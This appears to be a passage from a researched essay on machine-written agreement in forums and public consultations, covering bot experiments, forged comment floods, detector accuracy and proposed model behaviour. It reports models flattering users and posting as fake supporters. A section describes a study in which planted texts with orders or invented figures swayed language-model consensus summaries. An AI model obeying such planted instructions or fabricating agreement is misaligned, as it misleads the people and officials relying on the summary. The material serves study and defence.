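Each row of the table is a single session. Players in a session influence one another for 40 rounds, so one group may have agreed less than another for reasons unrelated to its share of agents. Another session with 33.3% agents, run on a smaller model, scored 0.73 instead of 0.53. Chen and colleagues think the smaller model's wording was too inconsistent to pull people towards it, but the gap could also be ordinary variation between sessions. Checking whether the dip in the middle of the table is real would require several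 groups at each share of agents.

The task is also very different from politics. The players had no stake in how a tangram was described, and disagreeing cost them money, whereas members who oppose a budget have a reason to hold out.

### Bots that add arguments

Machines can also widen the range of arguments in a discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether health care should use AI. The researchers had drawn up a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the discussion with the list, picked an argument that nobody had mentioned, and asked whether the group had considered it.

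| How the bot appeared | Distinct arguments per group, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Ordinary participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator labelled as AI | – | 16.6 |
| Participant labelled as AI | – | 16.4 |

Groups with a moderator bot raised about 8% to 13% more arguments. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference, so a bot can be useful without pretending to be a person. A bot that posed as an ordinary participant led individual participants to mention more arguments in the first experiment, but not in the second.

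Groups gained about one or two arguments each, fewer than the three the bot supplied, so people may have picked up some of its suggestions without thinking of others themselves.

Vuk and colleagues had also expected quieter people to join in, because a single dissenter can make it easier for others to disagree, as the lone opposing chatbot may have done in Lee and Lee's experiment. But participation was no more balanced with the bot than without it. In the second experiment, people in all the groups with a bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and those in most of these groups found the discussion less representative. A bot can apparently improve a discussion's content while making people feel slightly crowded out.

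### Bots that add facts

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested a bot that supplied facts. Around the 2024 American presidential election, 1,265 people rated how much they believed true and false political statements. One group then saw answers from three other participants, while the other saw answers from two participants and a message from the bot. The bot had information on whether each statement was true and tailored its argument to the reader's likely news sources and style of reasoning. Both groups could then change their answers.

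Beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it. The improvement held for both true and false statements, and both before and after the election. About half of the people who had a bot reported afterwards that they had interacted with one, so its influence didn't depend on everyone mistaking it for a person. But the experiment included no bot without personalisation, so plain facts might have worked as well.

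Participants also chose three of six accounts to follow in each round, so someone choosing at random would follow any given account half the time. Of the participants with a bot among the six, 70% followed it at least once, which is unremarkable given those odds. About 38% followed it in all three rounds, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

Proma and colleagues also report that people with a bot followed more accurate humans than people without one. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers calculated it. Before averaging the accounts each person followed, they removed the bot or, for people without one, the most accurate human. If someone follows three people whose errors are 1, 2 and 3, removing the most accurate raises the average error from 2 to 2.5. A bias of this size could account for much of the reported 0.46-point gap. The bias doesn't affect the main finding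 about people's own beliefs.

Both bots made arguments that depended on what was being discussed. The first would have raised other arguments in a different discussion, and the second would have argued the opposite if the statement had been false. A reply that praises every post would be the same whatever the post said. This difference probably explains why these bots helped, but nobody has tested it directly, because neither experiment included a bot that merely agreed. The second bot's benefit also depended on the bot having the right answer, and Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious version could spread false beliefs in the same way.

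### Floods of comments in official consultations

In a public consultation, an official reads the comments, and the group's conclusion may become a rule. American federal agencies invite comments on proposed rules, but the law doesn't require them to consider how many people are on each side. Marcum and Paine, two former federal officials who used to answer such comments, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that what matters legally is the substance of distinct arguments, so a thousand copies of one argument should count once. They add that large totals still attract attention to a rule and serve as a rough gauge of support.

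Organisers were faking such support before chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission was considering whether to repeal net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. According to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023), telecom companies hired public relations firms that flooded the commission with comments in the names of invented and dead people, to create an illusion of support for repeal. New York's attorney general later penalised companies that had helped.

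Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes Bloomberg's examination of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed rule on American retirement accounts. Some were in dead people's names, which is good evidence that somebody forged those comments but doesn't show whether a model wrote them.

Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment total on the federal site regulations.gov without writing the comments. The site asked anyone who attached a file how many people the file represented, and added whatever number they entered to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and saw its total rise from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000.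 The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September.

The most prominent recent case is the Southern California decision on gas appliances. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff contacted about 175 senders and received five answers. It also reports that the air quality agency found the messages suspicious but did not conclude that AI had generated them.

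Government Technology reports that the company behind the campaign told a trade publication it had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about one in 25 of them would have needed to respond to produce 20,000 messages, which is possible without forgery. People inside the agency thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the board's decision.

In a similar dispute that followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, some residents said they had never sent the comments submitted under their names about pollution rules, and critics alleged that AI tools had fabricated the comments. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the accused group claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The timing doesn't establish that the comments caused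 the delay.

Suspected floods of AI comments may also discourage real people from commenting. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the Southern California rules, told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible, and that the checks agencies add in response will put people off. Unlike the people Noelle-Neumann described, these people would stay silent because commenting had become pointless or troublesome, even if they felt sure that most others agreed with them.

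### When a model writes the group's conclusion

Agencies and researchers increasingly use language models to summarise what people have submitted. Such summaries can work well. In a British experiment in 2023, groups of about five people wrote opinions on public policy, and participants preferred AI-written consensus statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. They also thought the AI's statements reflected minority views better.

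In his doctoral dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used the opinions from that experiment to test how easily one participant could manipulate the summary. He replaced one opinion in each group with a text designed to steer the model, then asked seven models to write consensus statements. Some planted texts gave the model orders, while others cited invented experts or made-up figures showing overwhelming public support. He kept only cases in which the model had matched the group's majority before the replacement.

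| Original consensus statement | Changed to agreement by a text pushing for it | Changed to disagreement by a text pushing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 79% | 49% |
| On the opposite side | 58% | 35% |

One contribution in about five was therefore often enough to change the result, especially when the group was evenly divided. Texts that pushed for agreement also succeeded more often than those that pushed for disagreement. This fits GPT-4's tendency not to object in the Reddit experiment, though differences in the planted texts could also explain the gap.

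Invented support figures were among the weaker methods. Orders to the model had more effect, as did claims that agreement was impossible. The main weakness was therefore that models had trouble separating the opinions they were supposed to summarise from instructions they were supposed to follow, rather than that they treat popularity as evidence, as a reader might. An official would probably find the planted text odd, but someone who reads only the summary never sees it.

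Gudiño-Rosero then tried to protect one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the planted texts had swayed in 57.9% of cases. A filter caught more than 99% of the planted texts without flagging any genuine opinions, yet failures fell only to 47.7%. Small models are bad at counting opinions, so many statements still missed the majority after the filter removed the planted texts. Converting each opinion into a position with a list of reasons reduced failures to 41.6%. Training the model to tally the positions before writing reduced them to 20.2%, but the protected model also changed about 15% of statements when nobody had planted any text. All the models were small, and larger ones may be harder to steer.

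Even a careful tally is vulnerable to fake supporters. Because it counts one vote per participant, an operator who submits twelve ordinary, polite endorsements under twelve names gets twelve votes, and none of the endorsements needs to contain anything a filter would catch.

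## Detecting machine-written agreement and acting on it

Polite endorsements break no rules, so a forum that wants to discount machine-written ones has to work out where each endorsement came from. It can examine the wording of a single comment, the history of an account, or patterns across many accounts. For short compliments, wording is the least useful of the three. Patterns across accounts are more useful, but they don't distinguish a fake campaign from a well-organised real one.

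### How a program scores one comment

Fast-DetectGPT, the detector that La Cava and colleagues ran on Reddit comments, needs no examples to learn from. Its designers, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, start from the idea that language models favour words they rate as probable, while people choose words to fit what they mean. The program works in three steps:

- It runs the text through a language model, which gives a probability for every possible word at each position.
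- It draws about 10,000 alternative texts by replacing each word according to those probabilities, always using the original preceding words as context.
- It compares the probability of the real text with those of the alternatives.

The score is

$$d = \frac{\log p(\text{text}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average log probability of the alternatives and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Human passages typically score near 0 and machine-written ones near 3. On stories by ChatGPT, the program caught 87% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones.

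The score grows with the square root of the number of words, because the numerator grows in proportion to that number and $\sigma$ grows only with the square root of that number. If a 200-word machine text scores 3, a 50-word extract should score about 1.5 and an eight-word compliment about 0.6, which is hard to tell from a human score. Human compliments also use very predictable wording, such as "great post, thanks for sharing."

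Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine text, and the commercial ones now work well on long passages. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which the models imitated a particular author. The human passages came from well-known writers, so the detectors may wrongly flag more text by people writing in a second language.

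Detectors vary widely in accuracy. In a test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, summarised in BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source tools flagged up to 78% of human text as machine-written. The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates on short texts mostly stayed below 1%, but that the other two commercial tools did poorly on very short samples, which according to Chicago Booth were those under 50 words.

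A watermark can identify machine-written text without guessing from style, but it is less reliable for short comments. In one common design, software with a secret key marks part of the vocabulary, say half, as preferred at each position and makes the model more likely to choose those words. Anyone with the key can then count them. Suppose this raises the share of preferred words from 50% to 75%. A 200-word text would contain about 150 preferred words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A ten-word compliment would contain seven or eight instead of five, but about one in 18 human comments of that length would have eight or more by chance.

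Watermarks also work only when the developer has added one, and they are harder to detect in stock phrases, which leave the model few words to choose between. Even a clear watermark shows only that a model chose the words. If a member had a model translate her own opinion, her comment would carry the same watermark as one from an automated account.

### Detection below 50 words

A detector that works on essays can fail badly on comments if nobody resets its threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set the threshold of Binoculars, an open detector that compares two models' predictions, to flag about 5% of human passages of 200 tokens, or word pieces. At 10 tokens, about eight words, the same threshold flagged 29% of human passages. An average over a few words varies more than an average over many, so more human comments cross the line by chance. If the average human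 score is the same at every length, the false positive rate at length $n$, for a threshold set at length $n_0$, is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% rate. The formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens, somewhat above the measured rate, because scores on short texts varied less than it assumes. Two simpler detectors flagged fewer than 2% of ten-token human passages, below the 5% rate, because their average score for human text changes with length. They also caught very little machine-written text.

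Setting a separate threshold for each text length controls false positives, but detectors still miss most short machine-written passages. With the false positive rate held at about 5%, Binoculars caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10. Janga and Zhan therefore suggest that a detector should give no verdict at lengths where it catches too few. If the minimum were 30%, none of their three detectors would give a verdict below 200 tokens. A forum would also need to calibrate a detector on its own members' comments, because the false positive rate varies with the kind of writing. A single threshold for 50-token passages flagged 13.2% of human text from Wikipedia and 0.8% from news stories.

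Tests of other detectors mostly also find that short texts are hard to classify. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of machine texts, but only 32% when they cut the texts to 50 words. RADAR, a trained detector, wrongly flagged 61% of the short human texts, which is the only reason it seemed to improve at that length. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that on tweets, the best ready-made detector caught as little as 12% of machine text at a 1% false positive rate, and none caught more than 5% when the model had been fine-tuned to write like real users. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the most common length was 34 words among wrongly flagged texts and 14 words among missed ones, though this partly reflects how many texts of each length the test contained.

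A classifier trained on the right material can work on short text. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users and trained classifiers on the results. For messages of up to 50 characters, one classifier scored a machine-written message above a human one 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On real bot tweets from another source, the figure across all lengths was 72%. A forum can't assume that its machine-written comments will resemble the detector's training data, and the study also found that larger models and more context make messages harder to detect.

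### Human readers and the politeness test

Readers can't reliably identify machine-written comments. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) cite research in which people missed the signs of machine writing and took generated discussions for real ones. People also suspect machines where there are none, as participants did in discussions that Møller and colleagues ran without AI tools. The same suspicion can extend to whole political movements. After strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex, claims went viral that Russian bots behind the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK had fallen silent. In *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, Graphika found no notable decline in activity.

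Pagan and colleagues compared human replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit with one-sentence replies by nine open models. A classifier told the two apart with at least 85% accuracy when the models had only a description of the user they were imitating. When they gave the models examples of the user's writing and selected the most human-looking results, accuracy was still 70–80%. Toxicity and emotional tone remained among the strongest clues. Making replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real users had written.

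The study measured toxicity and emotion, so it does not show that excessive politeness gives machines away, though it is sometimes summarised that way. It also used mostly small models and tested its classifier on the same kind of replies it was trained on. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) did measure politeness, in replies to hateful posts. Machine replies had an average politeness score of 2.37, compared with 2.14 for human replies. About 20% of machine replies and 12% of human replies scored 6, one of the highest scores.

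That gap is much too small to identify anyone. If 2% of replies are machine-written, a score of 6 raises the chance that a machine wrote a given reply from 2% to 3.3%. The increase would probably be smaller in a friendly forum, because more of the human replies would be polite. If members suspect replies because they are polite, most of the replies they suspect will have been written by people.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong about most flags

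Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when machine-written comments are rare. If $b$ is the share of comments that are machine-written, $c$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

Suppose 2% of 10,000 comments are machine-written, roughly the rate Pangram found among longer Reddit replies. That makes 200 machine comments and 9,800 human ones. The last three rows use error rates from the tests above and, for Pagan and colleagues' classifier, assume 80% accuracy on both human and machine text.

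| Detector | Machine comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 0.1% false positives | 180 | 10 | 95% |
| Catches 90%, 1% false positives | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Fast-DetectGPT at 50 words | 64 | 98 | 40% |
| Pagan and colleagues' classifier | 160 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Binoculars at 10 tokens | 21 | 490 | 4% |

A detector that is reliable on one site can be unfair on another. Where a quarter of comments are machine-written, as may be true of longer LinkedIn comments, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones will have about 97% of its flags correct. Pangram claims a false positive rate of one in 10,000, which would be low enough even for Reddit. But the rates in its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* range from almost nothing for business reviews to 0.23% for recipes, so the false positive rate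 also depends on the type of text.

Detectors wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more often than others. Shill and Nandi cite one study in which detectors flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native speakers, and another in which light editing by a model raised a detector's false positive rate from 6.8% to 40.9%. Both studies concern older detectors. Still, if non-native speakers wrote a tenth of a forum's human comments, and a detector wrongly flagged 5% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's, non-native speakers would receive about 85% of the false accusations.

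### From one comment to an account

A platform can also assess all of an account's posts together, because errors that vary from post to post tend to cancel out, much as they do over a longer text. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged classifier scores for each account in a collection of real bot tweets. One classifier ranked single tweets correctly 72% of the time and accounts correctly 99% of the time. With 20 posts per account, it ranked accounts correctly 97% of the time.

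The bots in that collection were unusually easy to find. They belonged to fox8, a network of over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency and news sites and to reply to one another. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the network because its accounts had mistakenly tweeted ChatGPT's refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". Of 1,205 such tweets, 81.3% came from requests for harmful or negative content, and 2.0% contained positive content. A network that only posts compliments would rarely trigger a refusal, so it would be much harder to find this way.

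Averaging a detector's scores across a person's comments can't help when a new persona has posted only one. It also doesn't remove an error that affects all of a person's writing. If a detector tends to mistake a member's second-language English for machine text, averaging over 20 of her comments will make the mistake look more certain. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any punishment.

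An account's posting behaviour can be evidence of automation, whatever its comments say. Entrepreneur reports that LinkedIn's comment classifiers use posting patterns and volume as well as language, because someone using an automation tool may comment much faster and more often than other members. This should catch an account that posts hundreds of formulaic compliments a day, but it won't catch someone who pastes in one chatbot reply a week.

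### From accounts to campaigns

Campaign detection looks for accounts that act together. To find groups that probably share an organiser, it compares accounts' posting times, wording, topics and who replies to whom. According to a summary of the fox8 study by the Observatory on Social Media, a research centre, coordination patterns revealed the fox8 network, while the best text classifiers of the time failed to separate its accounts from human ones.

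*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argues that such patterns are common because many hired participants, who don't care about the cause as real supporters do, put little effort into inventing distinct personas or varying their behaviour. Language models weaken this clue, since varying the wording now takes an operator almost no effort. In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found that simple measures of similarity no longer grouped a campaign's messages together when a model wrote them. Even unreliable text classifiers could still reveal the campaign if it released a large amount of machine text at once.

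Counting a detector's flags is useful to a platform that sees thousands of comments, but does little for members reading one thread. At 10 tokens, Binoculars flags about 5% of human passages and 10.5% of machine ones. Among 1,000 human comments, it would flag about 50, and rarely more than 65 if its errors are independent. Among 1,000 machine comments, it would flag about 105, which is clearly more, even though most individual results are useless. Among the twelve replies to the translation proposal, it would flag an average of 0.6 if people wrote them all and 1.3 if machines did.

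*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines the scores of individual messages across users, time windows and topics. A few suspicious messages that mean little separately can stand out when related accounts post them on one new topic within a short period. Grimme planted GPT-written campaigns in streams of real posts, and the method recovered their patterns. In posts from the 2024 American presidential election, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The test with planted campaigns is the stronger evidence because Grimme knew which messages were machine-written.

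Large searches of this kind are practical. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation by European public broadcasters of at least 17.5 million comments left on their Instagram and Facebook accounts in a year. The broadcasters found coordinated hate speech, political campaigns and commercial spam, most often about Iran. Coordination doesn't show that a model wrote the comments, but it may matter more to a reader counting supporters than whether a person or a model wrote them.

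### When improbable agreement is real

Most of these methods estimate how likely a pattern would be if the commenters had acted independently. A very unlikely pattern is good evidence against independence, but it doesn't show that the commenters are fake, because real people can be connected too. Supporters of a real movement read the same newsletter, copy the same template and post on the same evening. Twelve members who have never heard of one another but use the same reply assistant produce similar comments within hours of a new proposal.

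Unanimity is an especially poor test for machine-written agreement. Eight independent commenters will all support a plan only about 6% of the time if 70% of members back it, but about 66% of the time if 95% do. A rule that flagged every thread with eight supportive replies and no objections would therefore flag the most popular proposals most often.

How often two accounts comment on the same threads is a better clue to coordination. Suppose two accounts each comment on 50 of a forum's 1,000 threads. If they chose threads at random, they would share two or three on average. Sharing 30 would be very unlikely by chance, but it could happen innocently if the accounts belonged to colleagues with the same interests.

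*Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (2017) describes telling campaigns from grassroots conversation as difficult in theory and in practice. It focuses on paid advertisements partly because they provide a clear definition of a campaign. A detector trained on such clear cases may not work on comments that a residents' association has asked its members to post.

A forum can group comments with similar wording and tell readers that they may share a source, even before it decides whether they are fake. Readers can then give the arguments less weight as separate evidence while still counting the people who hold them. Deleting the group would also remove comments from real supporters.

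### What each response does to the count

In the mixed thread from the start, what remains depends heavily on the kind of measure used. Of the twelve replies, two were considered opinions that a model had tidied, six were suggested replies that users had clicked, and four came from accounts building up reputation. The table shows what would remain under each measure, assuming that one operator runs those four accounts, the measure works perfectly, and readers ignore whatever it hides or labels.

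| Measure | Apparent supporters | Members who considered and backed the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| Label or remove all text a model worded | 0 | 0 |
| Hide generic comments | 2, if theirs are specific | 2 |
| Country labels | 12 | 2 |
| Proof that each account is a different person | 9 | 2 |

LinkedIn's approach is closest to hiding generic comments. Hutchinson describes new classifiers that rate comments for relevance and mark suspected AI comments as less valuable, so fewer appear in the default "most relevant" view. The company also limits notifications to comments it considers high-quality, which may spare a post's author some of the false encouragement. In LinkedIn's tests, people saw more than 20% fewer low-quality AI comments. The comments stay on the page, so anyone who goes by the total number may notice no change.

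Judging comments by what they add, rather than by whether a model worded them, is fairer to non-native writers but penalizes people who simply agree. Suppose eight real members support a plan and four oppose it, and twelve machine-written compliments raise apparent support from 67% to 83%. A filter that hides those twelve comments, along with four from real members who wrote only "I support this", leaves an even split. Readers would then underestimate support by as much as they had overestimated it before.

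LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button lets members flag posts they suspect are AI slop. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that views of content LinkedIn classified as slop fell by 40% within a few weeks. LinkedIn defined the category itself and took other steps in the same period, so it is unclear how much the button contributed. Flagging can reduce what people see, but it gives them no information about agreement. If a forum offered the button on comments, opponents of a plan could also use it against the plan's supporters.

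Labels leave the text in place and let readers decide how much weight to give it. Substack now lets users scan posts and comments for an estimate of how much AI contributed. A label could help a reader who would otherwise count an automated account as a member. But it would also lead her to discount a real supporter who used a model for translation, unless the label distinguished editing from composing. That distinction is hard to make from the text alone. Writing tools could record it in their own labels, but those labels would cover only text from participating tools.

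The absence of labels can also mislead readers. The reader who saw eight supportive replies thought there was a 10% chance that one program had written them all. If the detector would label such replies 90% of the time, seeing no labels should reduce her suspicion to about 1% and raise her confidence that most members back the plan from 60% to about 85%. If it would label them only 10% of the time, her confidence should barely change. A reader who overrates the detector will trust unlabelled supportive replies more than she did before the forum introduced labels.

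Country labels show where an account appears to be based. They could expose a foreign operator posing as a local resident, which matters when a forum is trying to learn what a country's citizens think. They would not have exposed the marketing firm in the Philippines whose accounts praised the Philippine president, and they are of little use in a forum whose members live all over the world. Emigrants and people who hide their location for safety could look like impostors, and an operator who disguises the accounts' location would gain false credibility.

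Proof of personhood checks that each account belongs to a different person. It corrects the reader's count more directly than the other measures because it stops one operator from appearing as a thousand people. LinkedIn plans to expand its verification of profiles and pages, according to Rogelberg, though confirming a name isn't quite the same as ensuring one account per person. Neither check shows that a person formed the opinion posted under their name. The six members who clicked on a suggested comment would pass both checks, as would supporters who post a campaign's messages from their own accounts.

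Identity checks mainly burden people with reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee criticising an employer, and people without the required documents. A system could in principle confirm that someone is a unique person without revealing their identity to the forum, but users would still have to trust whoever does the checking. Non-native writers are not disadvantaged, because the check does not depend on wording.

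A forum could combine such a check with a poll, so that readers don't have to infer support from comments. In Traberg and colleagues' experiment, percentages changed perceived consensus far more than comments did. A poll of verified members would count each member's support once and leave the comments for reasons and objections. But members could still vote without reading the proposal, and a low turnout could make the result as unrepresentative as the comments.

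## What models could do differently

Forums and platforms deal with a comment after someone posts it. A model is involved earlier, when a member asks it for a reply, and their conversation shows whether she expressed a view of her own, which no detector could recover afterwards. Changing how models respond to such requests could prevent some false agreement. Other changes could help with the comments that models post by themselves and the summaries they write.

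Developers' own documents support some of this. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Both companies also have usage policies that limit what customers may do with the models.

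### Praise that depends on the post

A model that praises every proposal gives readers no evidence about any of them. It could instead praise or agree only when its own assessment supports doing so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under OpenAI's new Model Spec, models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear and should approach questions objectively unless asked to take a side. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the company's definition of honesty, which is being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. It is less clear how these rules apply to a comment that the user will post as her own.

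Suppose a model praises 80% of sound plans and 40% of unsound ones. If a reader thinks a plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound, one compliment from the model should raise her confidence that it is sound to 67%. Eleven more compliments should not raise it further if they rest on the same assessment by the same model. The twelve comments also don't show how many members support the plan. If she takes them for separate opinions, she could become far too confident in the plan even though the praise is honest. If the model instead judged the plan unsound, she would see twelve apparent opponents.

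This change improves the evidence about quality but doesn't correct the count of supporters. The author may benefit most, since unearned affirmation may make people surer that they are right. But removing flattery wouldn't be enough, because people also need to see what conflicts with their view, as in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle.

The model could also replace the member's judgment with its own. It lacks information about the community's history, and she may like a plan that it rates poorly. If she has given her opinion, the model should write that opinion and tell her privately about any weakness it finds in the plan. It should use its own assessment only to limit praise it would otherwise have made up.

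### Asking before writing

A member who wants to be seen taking part may not have an opinion yet. If she asks a model for a comment without saying what she thinks, the model could ask her, and suggest not posting if the comment would only restate the proposal. That would stop the model's default approval from appearing under her name.

In the mixed thread, six of the twelve replies came from members who had clicked on a suggested comment. If the tool had first asked those six for their view, perhaps two would have considered the plan and backed it, one would have raised a concern, and three would have given up without replying. Readers would then have seen eight apparent supporters, four of whom had considered the plan, instead of twelve, two of whom had considered it.

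Those numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests that the form of the question would matter. People who used Møller and colleagues' ready-made replies chose agreement more than twice as often as disagreement. Many of the same people would probably give a quick yes to "Do you support this?", while "What would you change?" is harder to answer without reading the proposal.

OpenAI's guidance gives reasons both for and against asking users a question before acting on a request. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), told models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions" and to make a safe guess where they could when a request was unclear. It also noted that people who have to confirm every trivial action may start confirming automatically. But the October 2026 text that Mowshowitz quotes criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Its example is a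 user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can help her reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. When a user requests an empty compliment, this suggests that the model should ask one short question and then respect the answer.

People shouldn't have to justify their support. If someone only wants to say "I support this", the model should offer those three words, not a paragraph of reasons the person didn't give. The main drawback of asking users for their reasons is that some will find even one question annoying and give up. They may include shy members and people writing in a second language, whose views the forum wants to hear.

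### The objection nobody has raised

A thread full of compliments may be missing an objection that would change the decision. Before drafting a comment, a model could show the member the best objection that nobody has made. In Vuk and colleagues' experiments, a bot that suggested unmentioned arguments to whole groups widened their discussions.

In the earlier example, three members had noticed a mistake in the translation budget, and there was a 12.5% chance that none of them would mention it. Suppose a model points it out to six other members, and each has a 20% chance of raising it. The chance of silence falls to

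$$0.125 \times 0.8^6 \approx 3\%$$

If the model spots the mistake only half the time, the chance of silence is about 8%. All six members rely on the same model, so when it misses the mistake, none of them gets help.

Models could also distort perceived consensus by adding objections, which seem to have more effect than praise, as they did in Donati and Song's survey. If a model wrote the same objection into twelve members' comments, it would look as if twelve people had each come up with it. The model should therefore give the objection to the member and let her decide whether it is any good.

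A model that always looks for a fault would also be a poor adviser, because sometimes there is no serious objection. In the number puzzle, people did worse when the chatbot chose examples to contradict them than when it chose examples at random.

### One reply, rewritten

Suppose the proposal asks for money to translate the community's guides, starting with the setup guide, but none for later updates. The table compares an ordinary machine-written reply with one that the three changes above might produce.

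| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Empty support | "What a thoughtful and well-structured proposal! Translating our guides will make the community more accessible and help it grow." |
| Praise only what the model can support | "Starting with the setup guide makes sense, because new members need it first." |
| Ask for the member's view (seen only by her) | "What do you make of the plan? If you simply back it, 'I support this' is enough. If you haven't decided, you could wait." |
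| Offer the missing objection (seen only by her) | "The budget doesn't cover updating the translations when the guides change. Does that matter to you?" |
| The comment she might then post | "I'd back translating the setup guide, but I'm nervous about the cost. Who pays to update it when the English version changes?" |

The specific praise in the second row is more accurate than the empty reply, but on its own it could mislead readers more, because they would be more likely to believe that the member had studied the plan when she had contributed nothing. The final comment contains her support, its limit and a question the author can answer. Because the question came from the model, readers should treat it as one argument even if several members post it.

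### Editing without strengthening

When a member asks a model to improve the wording of a comment she has written, telling it to preserve her meaning isn't enough. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models can change the strength of an opinion even with that instruction. Before returning the edit, a model could compare it with the original, restore any lost qualifications, such as "probably" or "if the cost is reasonable", and point out sentences that had become stronger.

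A writing tool that kept more of each member's opinion would help readers as well as the writer, because the comments would give readers more independent evidence.

Refusing to edit can also distort a discussion. Models sometimes refused to edit original posts in the study that contained hate speech or other offensive material, and Tsirtsis and colleagues left those cases out of their analysis. The people who run a forum may welcome such refusals. But if models also refused to help angry critics of a plan while helping its polite supporters, only the supporters' comments would improve.

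Anthropic tries to prevent a related bias. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company asks Claude in its constitution to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% respectively on the company's test of this, in which a model does badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Because the test compares answers to people with different views, a model could pass it and still turn every user's lukewarm comment into a firm one.

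A model that keeps every hedge will keep some that are only habits or mistakes in a second language, which the writer may have wanted removed. She may also want to sound more certain than her draft does, and that is her choice as long as the model shows her the change.

### Models that post by themselves

When a model posts on its own, its comment doesn't represent any member's view, so readers who mistake it for a member's comment will count a supporter who doesn't exist. The model could begin such a comment by labeling it an automated reply. If the four reputation-building accounts in the mixed thread did so, and a tool had questioned the other six members as above, readers would correctly count four supporters.

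OpenAI's definition of honesty covers what a model does as well as what it knows. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban deceit, spam and impersonation. The 2025 Spec forbade a model to message a user's colleague on its own initiative to resolve a dispute. By the same reasoning, a model asked for advice about a thread shouldn't start posting in it. The new version of the Spec adds, as Mowshowitz notes, that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating, so it couldn't avoid disclosure by passing the text to another program.

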